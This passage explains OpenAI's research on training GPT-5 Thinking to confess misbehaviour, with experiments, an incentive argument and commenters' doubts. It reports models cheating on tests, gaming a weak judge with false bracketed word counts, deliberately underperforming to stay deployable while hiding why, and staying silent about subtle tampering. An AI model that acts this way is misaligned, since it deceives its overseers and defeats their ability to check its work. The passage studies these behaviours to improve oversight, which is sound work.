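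OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and inventing facts. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in a third of all cases, for example, it failed to confess about 13% of its violations. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from real confusion, as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

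The judge of the confessions doesn't know whether the model misbehaved, so the model could in principle deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they still expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so that cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that the judge believes a false denial of cheating half of the time. Confessing then earns more reward than denying as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time. This should be easy to achieve, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge has to check only that claim.

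An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. OpenAI asked a model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and used a judge that was bad at counting to score both the texts and the confessions. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The judge's weakness mattered less for confessions, though, since even a poor counter can check one sentence when the model points to it.

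Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective as a result, but training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

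Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly only about what people think to ask. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't what confessions are for. Unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning at all.

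Confessions raise the same difficulty as the human simulator. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues describes a model that does something people would find hard to notice and, when asked to confess, says what a person would say from the visible signs. Its false report that all is well is as hard to check as its original answer. The commenter expects confessions to help with today's models and obvious cheating, but not much with systems far more capable than people.

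Another commenter is more hopeful, because language models have many patterns of behaviour before this training starts, and honest reporting may be one that training only has to strengthen. If so, occasional errors in the reward would do little harm. A reply points out that models cope well with random errors but readily learn consistent ones, and people's mistakes consistently favour the simulator. The outcome would then depend on which pattern was stronger before training.

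The incentive to confess can reverse when misbehaviour is hard to explain. Suppose the judge would notice some subtle tampering unaided only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of it 5% of the time. Silence then succeeds in 99% of cases and confession in 95%, so the model earns more reward by keeping quiet. Confessing earns more only when the judge is more likely to catch a silent model than to reject an honest one. A developer can strengthen the incentive to confess by planting faults that the judge already knows about and rewarding the model for reporting them. This works only if the model also reports faults that nobody planted, and it may be able to tell the two kinds apart.
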